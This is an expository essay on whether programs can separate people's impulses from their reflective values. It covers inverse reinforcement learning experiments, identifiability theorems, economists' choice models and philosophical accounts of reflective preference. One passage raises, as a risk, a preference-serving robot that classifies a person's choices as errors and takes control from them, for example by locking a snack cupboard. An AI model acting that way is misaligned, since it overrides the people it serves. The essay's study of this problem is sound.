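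The dual-system program correctly learned that only system 1 liked donuts, provided it correctly modeled what system 1 expects. If system 1 doesn't foresee that system 2 will keep resisting, every step near the donut takes self-control, so the dieter stays well away from it. If system 1 does foresee this, the dieter passes one square away. A program that wrongly assumed no foresight made the same kind of mistake as ordinary IRL, but one that wrongly assumed foresight still got the order of preferences right. Peysakhovich says that nobody knows which assumption fits real people better.

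Peysakhovich also assumes that system 2's goals are the person's true ones, so the program can't test whether they are. The assumption is attractive partly because it gives a single standard for judging whether the person has been helped. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's preferences at breakfast conflict with their preferences beside the donut, and someone has to decide which ones count. Evans and colleagues make a similar decision when they treat the undiscounted values as the walker's preferences. Either choice could be wrong for someone who diets only because of a relative's remarks and would, on calm reflection, be happier eating the donut.

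Some impulses involve no conflict between now and later. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models system 1 as choosing each option with a probability proportional to its attractiveness, which may come from familiarity or from how much the option stands out. Such a model could describe someone who grabs whatever snack is at eye level.

### Leaving the program to find the bias

A program with a built-in model of temptation can misread mistakes that have other causes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that attributed every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft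 so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a neural network learn the bias from behavior. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts how a person will move. Once the network has learned to imitate the person's planning, the program can adjust the rewards on a new map until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

An algorithm can't infer both how a person plans and what they value from behavior alone, since a person walking to a cafe could be a good planner who likes it or a terrible planner who is trying to avoid it. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan in the same way in similar situations. They also needed one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the person's rewards for 7,000 tasks and had it infer the rewards for another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards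 but assumed that the person was close to rational, so they trained its network to imitate a perfect planner before letting it adapt to the person.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without random errors. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn for the person using the program's estimates, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

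| Program's approach to the bias | Average over all 12 kinds | Naive discounters who also make random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 98.5 |
| Learns the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86.4 | 75.8 |
| Learns the bias without that starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 |

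On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the most realistic of the 12 kinds of people are probably those who give in to temptation and also make random errors. For them, the version without known rewards did no better than the plain Boltzmann rule, though a different training procedure raised its score from 75.8 to 82.5. Nearly all the advantage came from knowing the rewards in other tasks. With a real person, someone would first have to find out what that person wanted in thousands of tasks.

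The program in the last row was the best at predicting behavior, but it recovered almost nothing of what people wanted. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids, it correctly predicted 71 percent of the moves of naive discounters who made no random errors, compared with 62 percent for the version that started from near-rationality. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one that recovered almost nothing of people's values.

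Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because neural networks plan imperfectly. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner that correctly assumed rationality scored 98.1 percent, while the two learned versions scored about 87 and 86. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favorable to learning, since the exact planner averaged only 71.9 percent over all 12 kinds of people and did very badly with some who made random errors. But it scored 96.1 percent for naive discounters who made no random errors, better than either learned version. Someone who sometimes gives in to temptation may still reach the best square often enough to reveal where it is.

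Shah has since rejected the project's original motivation. The thinking was that a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function, so its designers had to give it the right one, and IRL seemed a natural way to find it. "I just wouldn't agree with this now," Shah said on the podcast AXRP (2020).

### What a weakness reveals

When a program has the right model of temptation, a person's weakness can be useful evidence. In the lunch example, if someone who didn't discount the future walked to the cafe, the program could infer only that the cafe was worth more to them than the donut's total value of 1. Alice does discount the future, and from her walk the program can infer that the cafe's value is between 7.6 and 22.

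Chan and colleagues prove that irrational behavior can be fully informative in cases where rational behavior reveals nothing. Suppose a program knows that someone prefers chips to salad, but not whether by 1, 2 or 3 units. A perfectly rational person would take the chips every time in all three cases. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would take them 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, so the program could work out the strength of the preference by watching enough choices.

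The effect was large in Chan and colleagues' driving simulation. The program started with four possible reward functions and assigned each a 25 percent probability. With data from drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the probability of the true one typically rose to about 50 percent, but with data from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, it stayed at 25 percent. In smaller simulated worlds, seven of the eight biases they tried were more informative than rationality at some strength, though many of the stronger biases were less informative. They suggest training people to act shortsightedly when demonstrating tasks to robots.

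All of this requires the program to model the bias well. In one of the grids, a person who can think only four steps ahead goes for a small reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. But even a model of the wrong kind of shortsightedness can help. When simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, a program that assumed they discounted the future steeply still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule.

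This is encouraging, because psychologists don't agree on a single formula for temptation. But relying on it is risky, since in Peysakhovich's example of the dieters, a mistake about one detail of system 1 was enough to make the program infer that they liked donuts.

Developers who don't trust any detailed model of a bias can give less weight to choices that seem biased by lowering β for them. At β = 0, the program treats a choice as random and learns nothing from it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this idea to the human ratings used to train chatbots. It sets β for each response and criticizes methods that set it for the whole situation, because they also discount the judgments of people who avoided the bias. For example, picking salad beside an open bowl of chips is unusually good evidence of wanting salad, and a program that ignored every choice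 made beside the bowl would lose that evidence.

Lowering β is a limited remedy because it only makes the program learn less from a choice. Evans and colleagues' program can instead count Alice's trip for a donut as evidence that she wanted to eat at the cafe, because she passed up a closer store on the way.

### Inattention and inexperience

The party guest who eats a bowl of chips before noticing may have been more distracted than tempted. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models how limited attention affects drivers. In the model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road and tends to include an object if thinking about it improves the drive enough to justify the mental effort. Habit also affects what the driver includes. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default,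 while someone from southern California may ignore it.

Banerjee and colleagues' program works in the opposite direction from IRL, because it is given the driver's rewards and tries to infer the driver's habits of attention. They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 drives each. It estimated habits of noticing ice and traffic cones well, but was much less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers generally attended to parked cars whatever their habits, so the habits had little effect on their driving.

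Banerjee and colleagues also tried to use ordinary IRL to explain the behavior of a driver who overlooked ice. They gave the IRL program the true rewards and allowed it to add a bonus for driving on ice. The best fit was a more erratic driver who sometimes failed to reach the destination. This driver crossed the first patch of ice but mostly avoided the second, although the original driver had crossed both about equally often. A developer could have seen from this poor fit that something was wrong with the assumption of rationality, but would get no such warning in the case of the smoker who wants to quit.

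The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from a dataset of real driving, where it needed to observe each driver for about 12 minutes. The other cars followed routes that people had driven, but the drivers it studied were again simulated. Each simulated driver kept the same simplified picture of the road for the whole drive, and the researchers told the program which habits to look for. Using this approach for value learning would require a program to infer the rewards and the habits together, which Banerjee and colleagues leave for future work.

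Inexperience can also lead people to make choices that don't match their values. A new user of a film service may try musicals and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what a program can and can't infer from watching someone who is still learning what they like.

They first consider a person who is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks toward zero over time. To recommend films to this person, a program only has to copy their last choice. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, and the person's choices over 100 films lose at most 10 units of value compared with always watching the best kind, the program's recommendations lose at most 11. But the program can't learn how much the person likes other kinds of film. Someone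 who watches only thrillers may dislike other films or like all films equally, and their viewing record would be the same in both cases.

A program can learn more from someone who follows the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of their own tastes become accurate over time. If this person tries every kind of film and the program knows β, it can eventually use how often they choose each kind to work out how much they like it compared with the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture further guarantees for this case but haven't proved them.

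These results are reassuring about new users, whose early mistakes matter less as the record grows, but they don't help with impulses that last. The smoker already knows what cigarettes are like, and a program that copied their last choice would keep offering another one. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between a learner's mistakes, which fade with more observation, and a cognitive bias, which can be permanent. They argue that observation may not be enough to detect a bias, so a program may have to intervene.

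### From simulated people to real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated people in simple environments, usually with one or two biases that the researchers programmed. The simulations show that an algorithm can sometimes infer the value behind an impulsive choice when it has a good model of how the impulse works. They provide little evidence that anyone has such a model for a person who opens a video app because they are tired, bored, lonely and used to opening it at that hour.

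The simulations also give the program unusually complete information. It can recognize Beth's detour only because the map includes the donut store she avoided. Someone who leaves their phone in another room for the evening is also avoiding a temptation, but a log of their app use wouldn't record that.

The DVD rentals that Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman analyzed would allow a more realistic test. A program could learn from the order in which customers returned their films, then try to predict which films they would rent next. If a model of temptation is useful outside simulations, it should predict those rentals better than ordinary IRL does, particularly the documentaries that customers kept renting but put off watching.

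## Can behavior alone separate an impulse from a value?

The programs in the last section that recovered people's values all started with some assumption about the mistakes people make. When Shah and colleagues left that assumption out, their program predicted behavior well but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more data wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a complete description of what a person would do in every possible situation isn't enough on its own to determine what the person values.

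A person's policy depends on a reward function and a behavioral model that turns rewards into behavior, and the program can't see either one. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the behavioral model could ignore the rewards and always produce that policy. So behavior by itself can't rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew about milder kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best choices unchanged. A rational person's behavior in one environment may fit several reward functions that predict different behavior in another, but a program can resolve this by observing the person in enough environments. More environments don't help with irrational people, because a model in which choices don't depend on rewards can fit their behavior in all of them.

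### Five explanations of one person's snacking

Take the office worker who eats chips whenever she sits beside an open bowl and salad the rest of the time. Most people would say that she prefers salad and gives in to temptation. But other explanations fit her behavior just as well:

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Salad 1, chips 0 | Picks the better snack, except beside an open bowl | Always salad |
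| Indifferent | Everything 0 | Eats chips beside a bowl and salad elsewhere, whatever they are worth | Anything |
| Perfectly greedy | Whatever she does 1, the alternative 0 | Always picks the better snack | Chips beside a bowl, salad elsewhere |
| Perfectly self-defeating | Whatever she does −1, the alternative 0 | Always picks the worse snack | Salad beside a bowl, chips elsewhere |
| Weak-willed, reversed | Salad −1, chips 0 | Picks the worse snack, except beside an open bowl | Always chips |

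Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and self-defeating explanations degenerate. The explanation in the last row is the ordinary one with both her values and the way she acts on them reversed, so the two changes cancel out.

With two snacks and two situations, a helper could follow only four serving rules. Each one appears as a recommendation in the table, so the helper can't use her behavior to choose among them.

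Suppose the helper has to serve something anyway, and each snack could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible mistake loses her 2 units. A helper that always serves salad risks that full loss, while one that tosses a coin loses at most 1 unit on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one. With more options, the best guarantee is weaker. With ten snacks, picking at random may lose 1.8 of the 2 units on average, and no other method has a better worst case.

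### Are the silly explanations too complicated?

When several theories fit the data, scientists generally prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not exclude the self-defeating explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and degenerate explanations like this one are very simple by that measure.

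Suppose the shortest explanation of everything the office worker does is a million bits long. A program can run that explanation to find what she does in each situation, then assign 1 to that action and 0 to every other. If the code for assigning those numbers takes 200 bits, the greedy explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The other two degenerate explanations are about as short, and reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs.

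An explanation that is nearly as short as another can still be far less likely, because the standard way of turning length into probability halves an explanation's probability with every extra bit. If the weak-willed explanation were the shortest, 200 extra bits would make the greedy one about 10<sup>60</sup> times less likely, and a program that favored shorter explanations would choose correctly. (The reversed explanation would be harder to dismiss, since ten extra bits make it only about a thousand times less likely.) So Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the explanation people find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and argue for it informally.

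One argument is that a reasonable explanation of behavior has to contain a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this effect, called anchoring, would have to specify how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one set of judgments therefore adds information that isn't in the behavior. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate values from errors.

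These arguments are not conclusive. Anchoring changes what people pay, so even the greedy explanation has to include how strong the effect is for every product. The reasonable explanation adds only the judgment that anchoring is a mistake, which might not make it much longer. If people pursue fairly stable goals with a few characteristic weaknesses, describing them that way could be the shortest explanation of their behavior, even if the description is complicated. Failing to find a recipe after a long search doesn't prove that none exists, any more than the lack of a complete theory of physics proves that nature has no simple laws.

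Still, physicists can use experiments to choose between many of their theories, whereas the five explanations of the office worker predict the same behavior in every situation. There is also little reason to expect the shortest program that reproduces a person to be divided into goals and errors. The proof about behavior is sound, but the claim about simplicity is still a plausible conjecture.

An explanation's length also depends on the programming language. In a language where the single digit 0 stands for the weak-willed explanation, that explanation is as short as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which basic operations like flipping a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Most real programming languages qualify, though there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". A designer could invent a language with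 very short words for temptation and regret, but that would build a judgment about people into the language before the program had observed anyone.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A program could penalize explanations that take a long time to run, but the indifferent explanation runs as fast as the policy. It could instead require a person's values and way of choosing to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not a mixture of them, for example one in which the office worker is greedy on weekdays and indifferent on weekends.

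### Psychology papers and brain scans

Besides observing snacking, a program could read what psychologists have written about temptation, or what the office worker writes about herself. But writing is also behavior. If she posts that she wishes she hadn't eaten the chips, then under the greedy explanation, posting this can be one more thing she values doing. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that the result still applies if the program can read all of psychology, Wikipedia and fiction, because it can treat every sentence as an act without accepting any as true.

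Armstrong thinks a few labeled examples might be enough to get past this. If people label some cases as bias and others as preference, the program may learn the distinction and then read the psychology papers as intended. In a more pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalize. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very similar to a taste. One shopper pays more for a wine after seeing a high number, and another because the label is pretty. A program might reasonably group these together, while most people would call the first a mistake and the second a preference. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier with wrong labels, or too few to settle the ambiguous cases.

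In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their values should be the same in both, but their biases may differ, since people discount the future more in their actions than in what they say they want. Any difference between the two would be a sign of bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a program needs, and it is close to what researchers do when they compare click logs with surveys. But we can't tell from the difference which of the two is biased, since the office worker may approve of salad because she wants it or because a colleague is listening.

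Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob, who has been playing confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, the two motives have exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same move. Looking inside Alice's brain would provide a different kind of evidence.

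Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can tell the programs apart, so the theorem about behavior doesn't apply to someone who can see how the behavior is produced. However, the programs are easy to read because their variables have names such as "card estimate". A brain has no such labels, and a researcher who found a circuit that ranked outcomes would still have to assume that its ranking represents Alice's values.

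### The gym, with the right model of temptation

Skalse and Abate proved that even knowing exactly how a person gives in to temptation may not be enough to infer their values from behavior, and their gym example shows why. Joining is worth −1, the workout one step later −16, and the benefits one step after that 30. The person divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. The plan is worth +1 before joining, but the rest of it is worth −1 after joining, so a naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. A resolute person keeps to the original valuation, in which the workout and its benefits are together worth −8 + 10 = 2, and so exercises. Resolute people may have to remember when they made a plan, because what they choose in the same situation can depend on how long ago they started. This conflict between earlier and later valuations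 arises with every discount function except the exponential kind, in which value falls by the same fraction at each step and the three types behave identically.

Skalse and Abate then ask what unlimited observation would reveal about a naive or sophisticated person who chooses by a version of the Boltzmann rule. If the program knows the person's type, discount function and β, it can learn only how much better one option seems than another in each situation, at the moment of choice. For the naive person in the gym example, it learns that joining seems 1 unit better than not joining, and that exercising seems 1 unit worse than going home.

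Those two numbers also fit someone who likes owning a membership card (+1), slightly dislikes workouts (−1) and gets no benefit from them (0). This person joins for the card and has no reason to exercise. With β = 1, both people join 73 percent of the time and exercise on 27 percent of their visits. Even a program with a perfect model of temptation couldn't use these rates to distinguish the person who longs to be fit from the one who likes the card.

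They would need very different help. If neither discounted the future, the first person would join and exercise, because that plan would be worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, while the card lover would join and go straight home. Sophisticated people can also behave alike for different reasons. Someone who avoids the gym because they expect to give up behaves just like someone who dislikes both the fee and the workout and expects no benefit, but only the former would join if they were more patient.

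According to Skalse and Abate's theorems, this problem is widespread. In nearly every environment, for every reward function, there is another that produces the same behavior but would lead someone who discounts the next step differently to make different choices. Some ambiguity remains for exponential discounters too, but it is harmless if the program plans for the same environment with the person's own discount rate, because the same plans are then best under every reward function that fits the behavior. The program can't simply adopt a hyperbolic discounter's own weighting of rewards, because that weighting changes between the front desk and the treadmill.

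The theorems prove only that a misleading alternative exists, not that a program would choose it. A designer could exclude the card lover by assuming that workouts take a lot of effort and do people good. A designer could also observe people in a different environment, such as a second gym that is identical except that the benefits take one step longer to arrive. For the person who wants to be fit, exercising there would seem 16 − 30/3 = 6 units worse than going home, so they would do it on about one visit in 400. The card lover would still exercise on 27 percent of visits. The second gym separates the two because the program already has an accurate model of how temptation affects each of them. Without that model, several explanations could fit the same behavior, as five did for the office worker.

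### How economists fix the missing numbers

Economists began inferring preferences from sequences of choices more than a decade before IRL existed, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust describe the same gap between behavior and values in their 2026 review of both fields. In a model with ten situations and two possible actions in each, behavior supplies ten numbers. Even if the economist already knows the reward for one action in every situation, 211 unknowns remain: the other rewards, the discount rate and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

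They also give a formula that lets the standard model reproduce any person's behavior perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This closely resembles the greedy explanation, because it rewards people for doing whatever they already do. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a program has found anyone's values.

To close the gap, economists usually assume that people's beliefs about the future are accurate and that one action in each situation has a known reward. For example, in a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee, Sudhir and Wang modeled people reading serialized fiction and set the reward for quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong and predictions about new conditions may be wrong too, even though the model fits the data perfectly.

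The assumption that one option has a value of zero is especially doubtful for impulsive behavior. Suppose someone scrolls through videos to put off a lonely evening. Closing the app is worth −2 to them and scrolling is worth −1. A program that sets the value of closing the app to zero would infer that scrolling is worth +1, and might conclude that the person enjoys it.

Two other results are more encouraging. For people who fit the standard rational model, Cao and colleagues proved that observing them in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that some predictions about new conditions are reliable even when several reward functions fit the observed behavior. But correctly predicting how much people would scroll if videos cost more might not reveal whether they would be glad to scroll less.

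Tennis is an unusual case in which economists can identify errors, because they know what the players want. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional servers are trying to win the game, inferred the servers' beliefs about their chances from where they served, and attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs. But what people want from chips and videos is in dispute. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who don't optimize perfectly, or on telling whether such people have false beliefs or fail to act on true ones.

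### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program can't infer people's values without normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. These assumptions are premises about what people value or about which behavior counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

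In the office worker's case, two such assumptions are enough. The first is that when no bowl is nearby, she picks the snack she values more. This excludes the indifferent, self-defeating and reversed explanations. The second is that an open bowl doesn't change what a snack is worth to her, which excludes the greedy explanation and leaves only weakness of will. No record of her snacking could confirm either assumption, even though both sound obvious. The second would be false if people put out bowls only at parties and she values chips more when she is with other people.

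A more general program could use assumptions about regret, advance commitments or other people's judgments. Its designer might assume that a choice is probably an error if the person still regrets it a week later. If someone pays today to make a temptation unavailable tomorrow, the program could treat the payment as evidence of what they value and tomorrow's attempt to get around the restriction as a lapse. It could also count a choice as a mistake when most people who know the circumstances would call it one. In each case, what people said or did is evidence about their values only because the designer assumed a rule connecting the two. The next section covers which of these rules, if any, are credible.

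Armstrong's own proposal builds on the rule about other people's judgments. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong observes that people constantly interpret one another and often agree, for instance that someone is angry or that drink has impaired someone's judgment. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions they didn't get from behavior alone. Armstrong proposes extracting these assumptions and giving them to the program, and calls the problem of learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

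Evans and colleagues' lunch experiments give this idea mixed support, since people attributed the walker's choice of a donut to temptation mainly when they already had evidence that she preferred the cafe. Observers do seem to share these assumptions, but they may not agree unless they already know something about the person.

Commenters on Armstrong's post point out that the assumptions people use to interpret one another are also hidden in their heads, so a program can't infer them from behavior any more easily than it can infer values. People can also misjudge one another. If everyone at the office wrongly thinks the woman secretly wants chips, a program that judges as they do may make the same mistake.

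Armstrong agrees that extracting these assumptions is no easier than finding people's preferences, but thinks both are possible by looking at how people's minds work. When people imagine a situation, they label some outcomes as better than others, and Armstrong would treat these labels as the raw material of people's values. One commenter predicts that most neuroscientists would say they can't identify such labels now and won't be able to within ten years. Armstrong concedes that the neuroscience is mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

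Any assumption a designer picks affects how much control people keep. Once a program classifies someone's choices as errors, overriding those choices can, by its estimate, serve the person's inferred values better. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot built only to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would have reason to take control away from that person. In the office worker's case, the program could lock the snack cupboard. She might be grateful, or she might put a high value on deciding for herself, a value that none of the explanations in the table includes.

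Another approach is to change how people answer instead of the model that interprets their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that better fits the program's assumed model. This could make the feedback easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose the model.

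### Keeping every value that fits

A program can keep a "feasible set" of all the reward functions that fit its data and assumptions, rather than settling on one, and narrow the set as it learns more. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this to data from several people who all make mistakes. For each person, the designer specifies a limit on how much value their behavior loses compared with the best possible behavior. The program then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit.

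These limits act as normative assumptions. The person in the earlier example picks a video over an article in 80 percent of fast choices and 10 percent of slow ones. We can treat their fast and slow moments as two different people, and assume that the values of a video and an article add up to 1. If the article is worth 0.5 more than the video, the fast choices lose 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units of value on average, and the slow ones lose 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

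Suppose the designer assumes that slow choices lose at most 0.09 units and sets no effective limit for fast ones. The article can then be worth up to 0.9 more than the video, and the video up to 0.1 more than the article. If the designer swaps the limits, the video can be worth up to 0.45 more and the article only about 0.11 more. The data are the same in both cases, but the second pair of bounds favors the video because the designer trusted the fast choices.

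Kim and colleagues prove that adding people to the data never enlarges the set, and can shrink it to nearly the right size even if nobody in the data behaves well overall. They tested this in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten a journey. Each traveler knew about only one portal. The researchers measured how far the best possible routes fell short of optimal under the rewards the program inferred, where 0 is perfect. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one traveler and 0.043 with all 20. A standard program using the Boltzmann rule hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

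The method has two weaknesses that matter for impulses. First, a reward function that gives everything the same value always stays in the feasible set, because under it no choice is a mistake. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing it by looking for rewards under which the people in the data do much better than some baseline behavior that the designer knows or assumes is worse. Second, as they acknowledge, designers may not know the right limits. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the program's performance. The researchers could check against the true rewards in the grid, but a designer working with real people would first need some other evidence of what those people want.

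The travelers were also ignorant in different places, so one person's good choices could correct another's bad ones. Temptations, however, are often shared. If everyone in the data eats from the open bowl, adding more people gives the program no example of anyone choosing differently. Only the designer's declared limits then allow for the possibility that they would all have preferred the salad.

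## Why should a reflective preference count for more than an impulse?

Ruth has smoked for 15 years. Most Sunday evenings she decides to quit, and most Monday mornings she lights a cigarette. No record of her behavior can determine which wish a machine should serve, so its designer has to judge. Most people would side with the wish to quit, since smoking may kill her. But if her health alone settled the question, her preferences would be irrelevant, and the machine could throw out her cigarettes even if she had thought about it for years and wanted to keep smoking. Philosophers who give authority to reflection look for a reason in Ruth herself.

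### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt found a reason in the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. Ruth has two that conflict, one to smoke and one to refrain. Her "will" is whichever of them actually moves her to act. A "second-order volition" is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug or be moved to take it.

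Ruth wants to act on her desire to refrain, but on Mondays she gives in. Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates the addiction and always gives in. By forming a second-order volition, this addict makes one desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can therefore meaningfully complain of an outside force, even though the craving is plainly his too. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same craving and may also want to refrain, but doesn't care which desire he acts on. A wanton may still reason very well about how to get the drug. If one of Ruth's colleagues plans his cigarettes carefully but never asks whether he wants the craving to govern him, a machine that serves him can weigh his desires only by their strength.

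Frankfurt's account relies on the second-order volition Ruth has now, without idealizing it. Frankfurt allows that people can form these volitions capriciously, without serious thought, so they aren't necessarily reflective preferences in the sense used here. Frankfurt also meant to explain free will and what makes someone a person, not what is good for people or what others should help them get.

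In the introduction to the same collection, Watson objects that higher-order desires are simply more desires. Suppose Ruth wants to be rid of the craving only because her ex-husband used to sneer at it. It isn't obvious why this wish should outrank the craving merely because it is about the craving. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth-order one to give it authority, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the series, because the person has decided that no further question remains. But then the authority comes from the commitment rather than the order of the desire, which is roughly Watson's point. Watson would rather start from Ruth's practical judgment about what is worth doing.

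Watson also considers the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them from birth. They might act on exactly the desires they want to act on. A cigarette advertiser could similarly persuade Ruth that smokers are more interesting people, until she wanted to act on her craving. Watson admits in a footnote that this problem affects Watson's own theory too.

### What Ruth would want if she knew more

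In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt gives authority to rational desires, which he defines as those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at the right moments, without praise or scolding from anyone. Each time Ruth reached for a cigarette, she would picture the damage to her lungs and also the relief she was about to feel. Her craving is irrational if it would fade under this treatment. Her wish to quit has to pass the same test, and it might fade if it depended on a mistake, such as a false belief that smoking was causing her headaches.

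However, a craving for nicotine is partly physical, and Ruth's might survive any amount of vivid thinking. It would then be a rational desire by Brandt's test. Brandt could reply that her wish to quit would still be stronger than the craving once she had the facts clearly in mind. That may be true on Sunday evening, but it is much less certain at eleven on Monday.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) deals with this better by separating the person who has the information from the person who needs the advice. Ruth-Plus is a version of Ruth with complete knowledge of her body, psychology and circumstances, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. On Railton's account, what is good for Ruth is what Ruth-Plus would want her to want if Ruth-Plus were about to take her place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't realize he is dehydrated,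 and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to want clear fluids. Similarly, Ruth-Plus may know that Ruth has failed to quit three times without help but would succeed with nicotine patches. She would then want Ruth to want patches, even if she felt no craving and didn't need them herself.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith describes a fully rational person as someone who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and who also deliberates well, which includes revising desires so that they form a more coherent whole. On his view, Ruth has reason to do whatever a fully rational Ruth would want her to do in her actual circumstances, weaknesses included. Smith later illustrated this with Watson's example of a squash player who has lost badly and is tempted to hit the winner with a racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake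 hands, but the real player should leave the court, because going near the winner could end in violence. Likewise, a fully rational Ruth could chat with the smokers at eleven without being tempted, but a machine that got the real Ruth to do the same could make her smoke more. The fully rational Ruth would advise her to take her break somewhere else.

Smith also expects all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. That is a bold prediction, but the advice to Ruth doesn't depend on it.

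In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would predict what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act on these wishes where they agreed. The third condition resembles Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Since Ruth wishes she were someone without the craving, the machine would consult a Ruth who didn't have it. But Yudkowsky was concerned with everyone's combined wishes, and even after this extrapolation, people might agree that machines should let smokers decide for themselves.

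### Can one Ruth compare every life?

To judge whether she would be better off smoking or not, a fully informed Ruth would have to know what both lives are like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that she couldn't learn this from descriptions alone, because living a life can teach things that no report conveys. Living one life after another wouldn't work either, because the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel mentions an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of life society offers. Someone who has already lived several of those other ways can't find out what it is like to live without knowing about them.

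Even if Ruth could live each life, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end, she would still have to compare the lives using some particular set of tastes. The Ruth who smoked until she was 70 might remember the breaks outside as the best part of her day, while the Ruth who quit at 35 might find the smell disgusting. It is unclear whose tastes she should use to make the final judgment.

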